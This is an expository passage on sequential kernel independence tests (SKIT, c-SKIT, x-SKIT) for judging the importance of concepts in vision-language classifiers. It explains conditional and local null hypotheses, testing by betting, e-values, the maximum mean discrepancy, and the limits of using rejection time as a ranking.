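Whether the conditional null hypothesis is true can depend on which concepts the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst leaves out "paws". Among photographs with a tail, the average score is 0.85 with a stick and 0.62 without one. "Stick" is now conditionally important because it gives information about paws, which are no longer on the list. The classifier and the photographs have not changed.

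Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which a variable is conditionally null exactly when the function that produces the outcome does not depend on it. The main conditions are that the outcome is an exact function of the listed variables and that the tested variable can still vary when the others are held fixed. A classifier's output is an exact function of its embedding, which may contain hundreds of numbers, but generally not of twenty concept values. A listed concept can therefore become conditionally important because it carries information about something unlisted that affects the output.

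Adding concepts creates the opposite problem. If "stripes" and "striped" have identical concept values in every image, each is redundant given the other, so both conditional null hypotheses are true, even if the classifier's output is simply the average of the two values. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) points out that with two identical features there may be no unique smallest set of relevant features, since either one could represent the pair. Defining importance one variable at a time avoids having to choose between them, but it classifies both as unimportant.

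Exact duplicates are rare, and a small difference between two concepts can change whether a concept is null. Candès and colleagues consider an outcome that depends on $X_1 + X_2$ and a third variable equal to $X_1 - X_2$. Any two of the variables determine the third, so all three are null. If the third variable also contains any independent noise, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are no longer null, but the third variable still is.

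The main practical problem with near-duplicates is low power. Suppose the values of "stripes" and "striped" have a correlation of 0.98 and the output depends only on "stripes". A linear prediction from "striped" accounts for 96% of the variance of "stripes", since $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$. The null hypothesis for "stripes" is false, but a test can use only the remaining 4% of the variance to detect this. An analyst who finds neither word significant should try removing one of them before concluding that stripes don't matter.

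*ICON decomposition* (2026) handles overlapping concepts differently, by measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, averaged over every order in which the concepts could enter a regression. Suppose two identical concepts together explain 40% of the variation. Scoring them separately gives each 40%, which overstates their combined importance. Scoring each by what it adds to the other gives both zero, whereas averaging gives each 20%. This is a sensible way to share credit, but it scores concepts within a layer and does not test the classifier's output.

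In the extreme case, the list alone decides the answer. If the tested vector is a combination of the others, $c_j = \sum_{k \ne j} a_k c_k$, then

$$Z_j = \sum_{k \ne j} a_k Z_k,$$

and the other concept values determine $Z_j$ exactly. The conditional null hypothesis is then true for every possible classifier. One version of CLIP has embeddings of 768 numbers, so at most 768 concept vectors can be linearly independent. With a list of 1,000 typical vectors, each would be a combination of the others and no concept could be conditionally important. Teneggi and Sulam work with about 20 concepts, few enough to make exact redundancy unlikely, although synonyms can still cause trouble.

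### Local conditional importance

The third definition applies to one image. Let $z$ be the image's concept values and let $C$ be some subset of the concepts. Draw an embedding $\tilde{H}_C$ at random from the population of embeddings that have the same values as the image for the concepts in $C$, and let $\hat{Y}_C = g(\tilde{H}_C)$ be the resulting output. For a concept $j$ and a set $S$ of other concepts, the null hypothesis is

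$$H^{LC}_{0,j,S}: \hat{Y}_{S \cup \{j\}} \overset{d}{=} \hat{Y}_S,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. In other words, once the concepts in $S$ have their observed values, fixing concept $j$ at its observed value as well makes no difference to the distribution of the output.

Suppose $S$ contains only "tail". In a photograph that shows both a tail and a stick, "stick" is locally important, because the average score is 0.67 over all photographs with a tail and 0.85 over those that also have a stick. In a photograph with a stick but no tail, the score is 0.1 whether or not the stick's presence is fixed, so "stick" is locally unimportant. If $S$ contains both "tail" and "paws", "stick" is locally unimportant in every photograph.

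Teneggi and Sulam report a similar contrast with real images. "Fishing" may not be globally important for the dog breed "English springer", but it was locally important for a photograph of a dog in water.

The choice of $S$ matters as much here as the full list does for the global conditional hypothesis. With 14 concepts, each concept has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ local null hypotheses for a single image, because $S$ can be any subset of the other 13. These hypotheses are local only in a limited sense, because they depend on the image only through its concept values. Two photographs with the same values therefore have the same hypotheses, even if the classifier labels one a dog and the other a cat.

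Teneggi and Sulam also built a synthetic data set in which all three definitions give different answers. Each image is a four-by-four grid of coloured handwritten digits, and a network counts the digits of each kind. They study the predicted number of red threes and use the other predicted counts as concept values.

- Blue twos appear independently of red threes, so they are globally unimportant.
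- The number of blue zeros influences the number of green fives, which in turn influences the number of red threes. Blue zeros are globally important but unimportant once the number of green fives is known.
- An extra red three appears with probability 90% if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives is at least 3, and with probability 10% otherwise. Green fives are therefore conditionally important. But in an image without orange threes the product is always zero, so green fives are locally unimportant given the number of orange threes.

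These facts describe the true counts, while the null hypotheses concern the network's predictions. The network was more than 99% accurate, so its predictions should nearly always match the true counts.

### Zero coefficients in a bottleneck model

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) fits sparse linear models from concept values to labels. These models seem to offer an easier way to find unimportant concepts, because a coefficient of zero looks much like the global conditional null hypothesis.

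Candès and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the outcome depends on the variables through a weighted sum, as in linear or logistic regression, and no variable can be perfectly predicted from the others. The average of "stripes" and "striped" violates the second condition, and both coefficients are one half even though both concepts are conditionally null. The example in which the outcome requires exactly one of two variables to be 1 violates the first condition, and both coefficients in the best linear fit are zero even though the variables completely determine the outcome.

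Even where the equivalence holds, the coefficient belongs to the bottleneck model, a surrogate usually trained on the true label. Suppose many dogs face the camera, so their tails are hidden. A stick is then useful evidence that the animal is a dog, and the bottleneck model may give it a positive coefficient, even though the original classifier's score depends only on tail and paws. In Teneggi and Sulam's experiments on animal photographs, the bottleneck models had an average accuracy of 95.1%, against 99.5% for the original classifiers, so the two kinds of model must sometimes have disagreed.

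Some bottleneck models add a residual predictor to regain accuracy. This predictor maps the embedding directly to the label, so a concept with a zero coefficient can still affect the output through the residual.

High accuracy does not show that the coefficients describe the named concepts either. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a linear projection onto concepts followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier on the embedding. In its experiments, replacing relevant concepts with random strings barely changed accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that accurate labels do not imply accurate concept values.

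Teneggi and Sulam's definitions avoid the surrogate but also take the concept vector as given. Even a random string has a text embedding, and its global null hypothesis will usually be false. For example, with a linear head and normally distributed embeddings, the hypothesis holds only if $w^\top \Sigma\, c$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a vector with a random direction. The dependence may be weak, but a test could detect it with enough images.

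## Testing independence by betting

An analyst who wants to test whether a classifier's output is independent of a concept value can't know in advance how many photographs the test will need. The number may range from fifty for a strong dependence to thousands for a weak one. Starting with a small sample and adding photographs if the result is inconclusive makes an ordinary p-value invalid. For example, if an analyst checks a 0.05-level test of a normal mean after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the Type I error rate rises to about 14%. Teneggi and Sulam instead use a sequential test, which stays valid however often the analyst checks the results.

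### The wealth process

The test is a game played by an imagined bettor. It is based on an idea from Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2020) that if someone buys bets at prices that are fair under the null hypothesis and still multiplies their money by a large factor, this is evidence against the hypothesis.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In round $t$ she stakes a fraction $v_t$ of her current wealth, new data arrive, and a payoff $\kappa_t$ between −1 and 1 determines what she wins or loses:

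$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t).$$

She never stakes more than she has, so this wealth process can't become negative. She must choose both the fraction and the formula for the payoff before she sees the round's data. The payoff must also average zero under the null hypothesis, whatever happened in earlier rounds:

$$E[\kappa_t \mid \text{data before round } t] = 0.$$

This fair-game condition means that, if the null hypothesis is true, the bettor's expected wealth after the next round equals her current wealth, so no strategy can make her richer on average.

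Ville's inequality turns the game into a test. It holds for any nonnegative process that starts at 1 and does not grow on average:

$$P(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and the bettor plans to quit as soon as her wealth reaches 20. Quitting early can't make a fair game profitable, so her expected final wealth is at most 1. If she reached 20 with probability above 0.05, those games alone would contribute more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ to the expectation, which is impossible. The analyst can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The bound applies at every point in the game, so the analyst may stop at any time and for any reason.

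The time this takes depends strongly on the payoffs. Suppose the bettor always stakes half her wealth. If every payoff is 0.3, her wealth grows by a factor of 1.15 per round and passes 20 in round 22. If every payoff is 0.05, the factor is 1.025 and she needs 122 rounds.

Real payoffs fluctuate, and losses hurt more than equal gains help. Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, give the example of a payoff that is 1 with probability 3/5 and −1 with probability 2/5. Its average is 0.2, so the bets favour the bettor. The best fraction to stake is 0.2, which takes her to 20 in about 150 rounds on average. If she stakes half her wealth each time, the average change in the logarithm of her wealth is

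$$0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 \approx -0.034,$$

and her wealth eventually shrinks towards zero. It reaches 20 along the way in slightly less than half of all games. Overbetting does not affect the Type I error, but it can destroy the test's power.

### E-values and p-values

If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever she stops, so her wealth at that point is an e-value. A larger e-value is stronger evidence against the null. Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive.

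For any e-value $E$, $1/E$ is a valid p-value, because a nonnegative variable with a mean of at most 1 exceeds $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The reciprocal of a p-value is not generally an e-value, because $1/p$ has an infinite expected value when $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Shafer explains the difference in terms of bets. A bet that pays 100 when $p \le 0.01$ and nothing otherwise has a fair price of 1, but the bettor must choose it in advance. Treating a p-value of 0.01 as a hundredfold win amounts to choosing the best bet after seeing the outcome. Likewise, the wealth at a stopping time is an e-value, but the highest wealth on the path is not, because it is picked out afterwards.

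Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, illustrate this with eight coin tosses, all heads except the third. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. If the experimenter planned eight tosses, the p-value is 0.035. If the experimenter planned to toss until five heads came up in a row, the p-value is 0.078. A scientist who receives the data without the plan can't tell which p-value is correct.

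The e-value does not depend on the plan. If the bettor bets throughout as though heads had a probability of 0.75, her final wealth is

$$\frac{0.75^7 \times 0.25}{0.5^8} \approx 8.5$$

under either design. This flexibility has a price. The corresponding p-value is about 0.12, so the betting test does not reject at the 0.05 level, while the test designed for exactly eight tosses does.

E-values are also easy to combine. Suppose a first batch of photographs gives an e-value of 6 and a second gives 4. The analyst can multiply them to get 24 and reject at the 0.05 level, even if she collected the second batch only because the first looked promising. Multiplying p-values obtained in this way would not give a valid p-value.

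### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A bettor against independence needs a payoff that averages zero when the output $\hat{Y}$ and the concept value $Z_j$ are independent and tends to be positive when they are not. Independence means that the pair's joint distribution equals the distribution obtained by drawing each value separately from its own population, so the payoff is based on a measure of how far apart these two distributions are.

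This measure uses a kernel, a function $k(a, b)$ that says how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $s$ sets how quickly it falls. For pairs of output and concept value, the kernel is the product of a kernel for each.

Averaging a point's similarity to everything in a distribution $P$ gives the mean embedding, $\mu_P(a) = E[k(X, a)]$ with $X$ drawn from $P$. It is high where $P$ has many values nearby. The difference $\mu_P - \mu_Q$ is therefore positive where $P$ is more concentrated than $Q$ and negative where it is less so. Up to scale, this difference is the witness function, the function whose averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ most among all functions of a given size in the space the kernel defines. The difference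 between those averages is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square can be computed from similarities alone:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E[k(X, X')] + E[k(W, W')] - 2E[k(X, W)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $W$ and $W'$ are independent draws from $Q$. When $P$ is the joint distribution of two variables and $Q$ is their distribution under independence, the squared MMD is also known as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

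The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The linear kernel, $k(a, b) = ab$, lacks this property. If we use it for both the output and the concept value, the MMD equals the absolute value of their covariance, so it misses any dependence that leaves the covariance at zero.

### The SKIT procedure

Podkopaev and colleagues combined these parts to create the sequential kernelized independence test (SKIT). Teneggi and Sulam apply it to one concept at a time. Round $t$ goes as follows.

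1. From the $2(t-1)$ photographs used so far, estimate the difference between the mean embedding of the real pairs and that of independent pairs. Call this function $\rho_t$.
2. Take two new photographs, with outputs and concept values $(\hat{y}_1, z_1)$ and $(\hat{y}_2, z_2)$.
3. Swap the concept values to get $(\hat{y}_1, z_2)$ and $(\hat{y}_2, z_1)$. Each of these combines an output with a concept value from an unrelated photograph, which imitates independence.
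4. Compute the payoff
$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(\hat{y}_1, z_1) + \rho_t(\hat{y}_2, z_2) - \rho_t(\hat{y}_1, z_2) - \rho_t(\hat{y}_2, z_1)\big).$$
5. Update the wealth, and reject the null hypothesis if it has reached $1/\alpha$.
6. Otherwise, choose the next betting fraction and continue.

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. The bettor stakes nothing in the first round because there are no earlier photographs to learn from.

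The linear kernel shows what kind of bet this is. In that case $\rho_t(\hat{y}, z) = \hat{C}\hat{y}z$, where $\hat{C}$ is the covariance in the earlier photographs, and the expression inside tanh becomes

$$\hat{C}(\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2)(z_1 - z_2).$$

If the covariance has been positive so far, the bettor bets that the photograph with the higher output will also have the higher concept value. Suppose $\hat{C}$ is 0.5, the two outputs differ by 1.6 and the concept values differ by 1.2 in the same direction. The payoff is $\tanh(0.96) \approx 0.74$, and a stake of one half multiplies the wealth by 1.37. If the concept values had differed in the opposite direction, the payoff would have been −0.74 and the wealth would have been multiplied by 0.63.

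Under the null hypothesis, the real and swapped arrangements are equally likely, so the distribution of the expression inside tanh is symmetric about zero. Since $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$, the payoff averages zero. This argument works for any function $\rho_t$, provided the analyst fixes it before the new photographs arrive. A poor kernel or a badly estimated $\rho_t$ reduces the test's power but cannot increase its Type I error. The analyst also does not need to know the distribution of the outputs or of the concept values.

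The argument does need the two photographs in a round to be independent draws from the same population. Podkopaev and colleagues relax this slightly. If the data drift, the test stays valid as long as only one of the two distributions, outputs or concept values, changes at a time. They simulated independent variables whose averages both drifted in a wave but were the same for both observations in a pair. An ordinary fixed-sample test falsely detected dependence because of the shared drift, whereas SKIT kept its error rate.

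The betting fraction comes from a rule called the online Newton step. It starts at zero, rises after wins and falls after losses:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{2}{2 - \ln 3} \cdot \frac{z_t}{a_t}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\kappa_t}{1 + v_t\kappa_t}, \qquad a_t = 1 + \sum_{i \le t} z_i^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the rate at which a slightly larger stake would have raised the logarithm of the wealth in round $t$, not a concept value. The denominator $a_t$ grows as evidence accumulates, which makes the steps smaller. Podkopaev and colleagues keep the fraction between 0 and 0.5, while Teneggi and Sulam allow it to reach 1. Early steps are large. If the first nonzero payoff is 0.3, the rule moves the fraction from 0 to about 0.61, or to 0.5 under the lower cap. An analyst could also average the wealth over many fixed fractions, which is valid too and avoids relying on a single fraction that might be a bad choice.

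SKIT's computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds, because it compares each new pair with all the earlier photographs. One calculation of a fixed-sample kernel test takes a similar amount of time, but the test usually needs hundreds of repetitions on shuffled data to find its rejection threshold. SKIT doesn't need these repetitions because its threshold is always $1/\alpha$.

### Two synthetic datasets

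Teneggi and Sulam checked their tests on two synthetic datasets in which they knew the true dependences. In the first dataset, the concept values are three normal variables. $Z_1$ has mean 1, $Z_2$ has mean −1, and $Z_3$ equals $Z_1$ plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 for $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and the noise. The response is

$$Y = S\big(\beta_1 Z_1 + (\beta_3 + \beta_2 Z_2)\, Z_3\big) + \epsilon,$$

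where $S$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is noise with standard deviation 0.01. The coefficients switch dependences on and off. If $\beta_2 = 0$, the response is independent of $Z_2$. If $\beta_1 = 0$, it is independent of $Z_1$ once the other two values are known, although $Z_1$ may still affect it through $Z_3$. And if a particular case has $Z_3 = 0$, its value of $Z_2$ makes no difference, because the two are multiplied together.

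For the marginal test of $Z_2$, they drew 1,000 observations and repeated the test 100 times for each value of $\beta_2$, at the 0.05 level. When $\beta_2$ was zero, the test rejected in less than 5% of the repetitions. It rejected sooner as $\beta_2$ increased. The linear kernel also worked here, which makes sense because $Z_3$ is 1 on average, so the response tends to rise with $Z_2$ when $\beta_2$ is positive. However, it generally rejected less often and later than the Gaussian kernel.

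A hundred repetitions give only a rough estimate of an error rate. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 6% chance of five or fewer false rejections. The proof is better evidence of validity than the simulation, which mainly shows that the software does what the proof assumes.

The second dataset consists of images of coloured digits, and the network predicts the number of red threes in each. The numbers of blue zeros and orange threes are each 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens are each 1 or 2. The number of green fives is one more than the number of blue zeros with probability 3/4, and takes each of the other two values between 1 and 3 with probability 1/8. Teneggi and Sulam trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 of these images and tested its rounded predictions, adding a little uniform noise to make them continuous. The network's own counts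 serve as the concept values, so the experiment uses no concept vectors.

The rule for the extra red three implies how strongly each digit should be related to the output. The table gives the probability of an extra red three for each possible count of another digit.

| Digit | Lowest number | Middle number | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange threes | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Green fives | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
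| Blue zeros | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Blue twos | 0.37 | – | 0.37 |
| Purple sevens | 0.37 | – | 0.37 |

Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times, with sample sizes of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, and found that both kernels controlled the Type I error for blue twos and purple sevens. When they ordered the digits by how soon the test rejected, these two came last at every sample size, and the order was stable overall.

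Such an ordering can look more informative than it is. Orange threes and green fives have the same marginal relation to the number of red threes, so neither should rank above the other. If one does, it is because of chance or small errors in the network's counts.

### Rejection time as a ranking

Teneggi and Sulam propose using rejection time as a measure of importance, so that a concept counts as more important if its test rejects sooner. They argue that p-values can't provide such a ranking because p-values don't measure effect sizes. Rejection times are useful when nearly all concepts on a list are significant, because they can separate concepts that the test decisions alone leave tied.

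There is some theory behind the idea. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, studied a related test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With $\Delta$ the MMD between the distributions and $\sigma^2$ a measure of the spread of the data, they proved that the expected rejection time is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \ln(1/\alpha\Delta)}{\Delta^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

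When the first term dominates, halving the MMD makes this bound roughly four times as large. They also proved that, for some distributions, no valid test can do much better if it is certain to reject eventually.

For independence testing, Podkopaev and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the wealth grows in the long run by at least a quarter of the squared MMD per round. If the squared MMD is 0.04, for example, the logarithm grows by at least 0.01 per round, and at that rate the wealth would reach 20 in about 300 rounds.

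Both results are bounds, so they do not establish a ranking of concepts. The test for a concept with a smaller MMD can still reject sooner than the test for one with a larger MMD, especially if its payoffs vary less. The results also apply to different versions of the test. Shekhar and Ramdas update the witness function by a different method. Podkopaev and colleagues proved their growth rate for a version that scales the witness function to a fixed size and does not use tanh. For the tanh version, they proved only that the Type I error is controlled. Teneggi and Sulam say that their tests adapt to the difficulty of the problem in practice, but leave guarantees on rejection times as an open question.

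The order also depends on choices unrelated to the classifier, such as the kernel. Podkopaev and colleagues ran a linear-kernel test on two coordinates of a random point on a sphere, which are dependent but uncorrelated. The test rejected independence no more often than the significance level allows. A concept related to the output in this way would rank last with a linear kernel but could rank high with a Gaussian one.

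The bandwidth $s$ also affects the test. If $s$ is much larger than the spread of the concept values, the kernel treats all photographs as nearly identical and the payoffs are tiny. If $s$ is very small, the kernel treats each photograph as similar only to itself, and the earlier ones are of little use for predicting the next pair. With one fixed bandwidth for all concepts, a concept could rank low just because its values cover a narrow range. Teneggi and Sulam reduce this problem by setting the bandwidth from the distances between observations, using the median distance for the synthetic data and the 90th percentile for the global tests on photographs.

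The betting strategy can even reverse the order in which the tests for two concepts reject. Suppose one concept has a steady payoff of 0.05 and another has the fluctuating payoff from the earlier example, which is 1 or −1 and averages 0.2. If the bettor always stakes a fifth of her wealth, the test rejects after about 150 rounds on average for the fluctuating concept and after 302 for the steady one. If she always stakes half, the test rejects after 122 rounds for the steady concept, but in more than half of the games it never rejects for the fluctuating one. An adaptive rule such as the online Newton step should make such reversals less common, but the variability of the payoffs still affects the rejection time.

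Small payoffs are a further problem. Even a bettor who stakes everything in each round needs an average payoff of at least 0.015 to reach a wealth of 20 within 200 rounds. In their tanh version, Podkopaev and colleagues divide the difference between real and swapped pairs by the spread of earlier differences, so that weak signals still give sizeable payoffs. Teneggi and Sulam's formula omits this step.

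He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, point out that wealth grows slowly under weak dependence, even with a well-chosen statistic, and that simply scaling up the payoffs would break the requirement that wealth stay nonnegative. They instead divide the payoff by an estimate of its usual size from past data, which brings its average close to 1 under any detectable dependence. This should help a test find weak dependences, but it would also remove much of the difference in average payoff between strong and weak concepts, which may make the test less useful for ranking them.

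Rare concepts are also at a disadvantage. Suppose a concept value is either 0 or 1 and the concept appears in 1% of photographs. If both photographs in a round have the same value, swapping changes nothing and the payoff is zero. The values differ in only about 2% of rounds. Wealth can at most double in a round, so the bettor needs at least five wins to get from 1 to 20. Getting five rounds with different values takes about 250 rounds on average, even if the concept completely changes the output whenever it appears. The test can easily reject sooner for a common concept with a modest effect.

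Rejection time measures how easily one test detects dependence in one population of photographs. The result of a single run also depends on the order of the photographs, so Teneggi and Sulam average over 100 repetitions. The Type I error guarantee covers each decision to reject but not the claim that one concept matters more than another. An analyst making that claim should at least check that the concepts keep the same ranking with different kernels, bandwidths and betting strategies.

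## Conditional and local tests on vision-language embeddings

SKIT simulates independence by swapping concept values between two photographs, but this doesn't work for a conditional hypothesis. Swapping the values of "stick" between a photograph of a dog and one of a fish breaks the relation between sticks and the classifier's output, but it also breaks their relation to tails and paws. The bettor could then win even if sticks give no information about the output beyond what tails and paws already give. A conditional test needs replacement values that keep the concept's relation to the other concepts and lose only its relation to the output.

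### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues introduced the conditional randomization test to produce such values. For each photograph, the analyst draws a new value $\tilde{Z}_j$ from the distribution of $Z_j$ given the photograph's other concept values, without looking at the output. If the global conditional null hypothesis is true, then

$$(\hat{Y}, Z_j, Z_{-j}) \overset{d}{=} (\hat{Y}, \tilde{Z}_j, Z_{-j}).$$

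The two sides can differ only in how the tested value depends on the rest of the triple. The real value follows its distribution given $\hat{Y}$ and $Z_{-j}$, and the drawn value follows its distribution given $Z_{-j}$ alone. Under the null hypothesis, the two distributions are the same.

In the invented dog photographs used earlier, 30% of those with both a tail and paws also show a stick, so for such a photograph the draw for "stick" is "present" with probability 0.3. The score is 0.9 with or without a stick, so the real and drawn values cannot be told apart. For a photograph with a tail but no stick, the draw for "paws" is "present" with probability 0.65, so it will sometimes assign "no paws" to a photograph that scored 0.9. This never happens with the real values, and a test can detect the difference.

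The original test uses a fixed sample:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how strongly the concept is associated with the output, and compute it on the real data.
2. Redraw the tested concept's value in every photograph and compute the statistic again. Do this $K$ times to get $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$.
3. Compute the p-value
$$p = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(T^{(k)} \ge T\big)\right).$$

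The p-value is valid for any statistic, any sample size and any relation between the concepts and the output. Standard methods lack this guarantee. When Candès and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with 500 observations and 200 variables, the usual logistic regression p-value for a variable with no effect fell below 0.05 in 17% of them. But their test needs the model-X assumption, which is that the analyst knows the distribution of the tested variable given the others. For concepts, the analyst can estimate this distribution from unlabelled images, which are usually easy to get.

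The test can be slow. Its smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so $K$ must be at least 399 to meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for 20 concepts. Testing all 20 then requires at least 7,980 redraws, each of one concept's values across the whole dataset.

### The c-SKIT procedure

Teneggi and Sulam combined the conditional randomization test with betting in a procedure called c-SKIT. It uses the same wealth process as SKIT but takes one photograph per round instead of two. Round $t$ goes as follows.

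1. From the earlier photographs, compute the mean embedding of the real triples minus the mean embedding of the triples with drawn values. Call this function $\rho_t$. Its kernel is the product of three kernels, for the output, the tested concept and the list of other concept values.
2. Take a new photograph, with output $\hat{y}$ and concept values $z_j$ and $z_{-j}$.
3. Draw a replacement $\tilde{z}_j$ from the distribution of $Z_j$ given $z_{-j}$.
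4. Compute the payoff
$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(\hat{y}, z_j, z_{-j}) - \rho_t(\hat{y}, \tilde{z}_j, z_{-j})\big).$$
5. Update the wealth and continue as in SKIT.

Under the null hypothesis, the real and drawn triples are interchangeable, so the bet is fair for the same reason as in SKIT, and a badly estimated $\rho_t$ reduces only the test's power. However, the bet is fair only if the draws in step 3 come from the right distribution.

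Each photograph needs a single draw, and the test stops as soon as it rejects. Teneggi and Sulam estimate that a fixed-sample test would redraw the dataset about a hundred times. But using one draw adds randomness, so two analysts who test the same photographs in the same order can reach different decisions.

### Why the linear kernel failed

Teneggi and Sulam tested c-SKIT on their synthetic normal data, where they knew the exact distribution to draw from. Given $Z_3$, the first concept value is normal with mean $(Z_3 + 1)/2$ and variance 1/2. They again ran the test 100 times on 1,000 observations. With a Gaussian kernel, it controlled its error rate when $\beta_1$ was zero and rejected sooner as $\beta_1$ increased. With a linear kernel, it never rejected at any value of $\beta_1$. The linear kernel also almost never rejected for any digit in the digit-counting task.

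They explain this by the fact that a linear kernel is not characteristic. If we use a linear kernel for each part of the triple, the test can detect a difference only through the vector

$$E\big[\hat{Y}\,(Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j)\,Z_{-j}\big].$$

Suppose the output equals the concept value $Z_j$, and the other concept values are independent of it and have mean zero. The vector is then $\text{Var}(Z_j)\,E[Z_{-j}] = 0$, so the linear kernel misses the dependence at every sample size, even though $Z_j$ fully determines the output. A product of Gaussian kernels is characteristic, so any difference between the distributions of the real and drawn triples gives a positive MMD.

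This may not be the full explanation for the normal data, because the other two concept values average −1 and 1 there and the vector is generally not zero. Noise is a second problem. The linear kernel multiplies $Z_1 - \tilde{Z}_1$ by the output itself instead of by the output's deviation from its average. Each payoff is therefore mostly a random difference between the real and drawn values, scaled by a typical output, which could easily hide a weak signal in 1,000 observations.

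A Gaussian kernel still needs enough data. In the digit task, 100 images were too few for c-SKIT, which ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

### From image patches to sets of features

The first local tests measured the importance of parts of the input, such as image patches or words. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that testing for ordinary conditional independence is useless here, because a neural network's output is an exact function of all its inputs. Changing any input will alter the output at least slightly, so the null hypothesis is false for every pixel.

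They instead test whether part of a single image has a surprising effect on the output. Their interpretability randomization test replaces a patch with $K$ random alternatives that are plausible given the rest of the image, and runs the network on each altered image. The p-value is the share of altered images whose output is at least as high as the original's, with 1 added to both counts as before. A faster version replaces each patch only once and uses the selection rule from knockoffs.

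The results depend heavily on the quality of the replacements. Burns and colleagues used an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, to explain an image classifier's predictions. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the faster test also selected the sky as important. Burns and colleagues attribute this to an unrealistic fill. They also shifted automatically chosen patches by one pixel in each direction and repeated the test. On average, the patches shared by any two of the resulting selections made up 75% of all the patches in either one.

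Users may not expect that, under this null hypothesis, a patch can be unimportant even when the network relies on what it shows, because its content can be guessed from the rest of the picture. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, and every plausible fill for a patch of grass is more grass, replacing the patch hardly changes the output and the test detects no effect.

This test always holds the rest of the image fixed. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, allow the analyst to fix any set of features instead, in what they call an explanation randomization test. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from age, blood pressure, weight and height, and a doctor wants to know whether age matters once blood pressure and weight are known. The test compares two groups of outputs:

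- outputs for random patients who share this patient's blood pressure, weight and age
- outputs for random patients who share this patient's blood pressure and weight, with no restriction on age.

The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution. The analyst draws $L$ patients for the first group and computes a statistic such as the mean output, then does the same $K$ times for the second group. The rank of the first statistic among the others gives the p-value. If the doctor fixes every feature except age, the first group contains only the patient's own output, and the procedure becomes the test of Burns and colleagues.

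Teneggi and colleagues designed the test to give a statistical meaning to Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among features. A Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's contributions, where each contribution $\gamma$ is the expected change in output when the feature is fixed in addition to some set of others. For outputs between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$ and many null draws, they prove that the expected p-value is at most $1 - \gamma$. A contribution of 0.3 guarantees only that the expected p-value is at most 0.7. The bound is useful only when the contribution is close to 1, which is rare when several features contribute to the prediction.

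They also show that when $L$ is very large and the statistic is the mean, the p-value is $1/(K+1)$ for any positive $\gamma$, however small. As with the t-test on TCAV scores, the analyst can therefore get a significant result for a trivial change in output just by running the program for longer. Here, though, the null hypothesis is exactly true for a feature with no effect, and the test controls its error rate in that case.

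### The x-SKIT procedure

Teneggi and Sulam moved this local test from input features to concepts and replaced the p-value with a wealth process. Their procedure, x-SKIT, takes one image's concept values $z$, the concept $j$ to test, and a set $S$ of other concepts. Each round has five steps.

1. From the outputs in earlier rounds, compute the mean embedding of those with concept $j$ fixed minus the mean embedding of those without. Call this function $\rho_t$.
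2. Draw an embedding at random from the population of embeddings that match the image on the concepts in $S$ and on $j$. Draw a second one that has to match only on the concepts in $S$.
3. Run the classifier's head on both to get the outputs $\hat{y}_{S \cup \{j\}}$ and $\hat{y}_S$.
4. Compute the payoff $\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(\hat{y}_{S \cup \{j\}}) - \rho_t(\hat{y}_S)\big)$.
5. Update the wealth and continue as in the other two tests.

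The test samples whole embeddings because concept values alone don't determine the output. Many 768-number embeddings share the same 14 concept values, and the head may score them differently. Sampling embeddings is still much easier than sampling images, and doesn't require running the encoder again.

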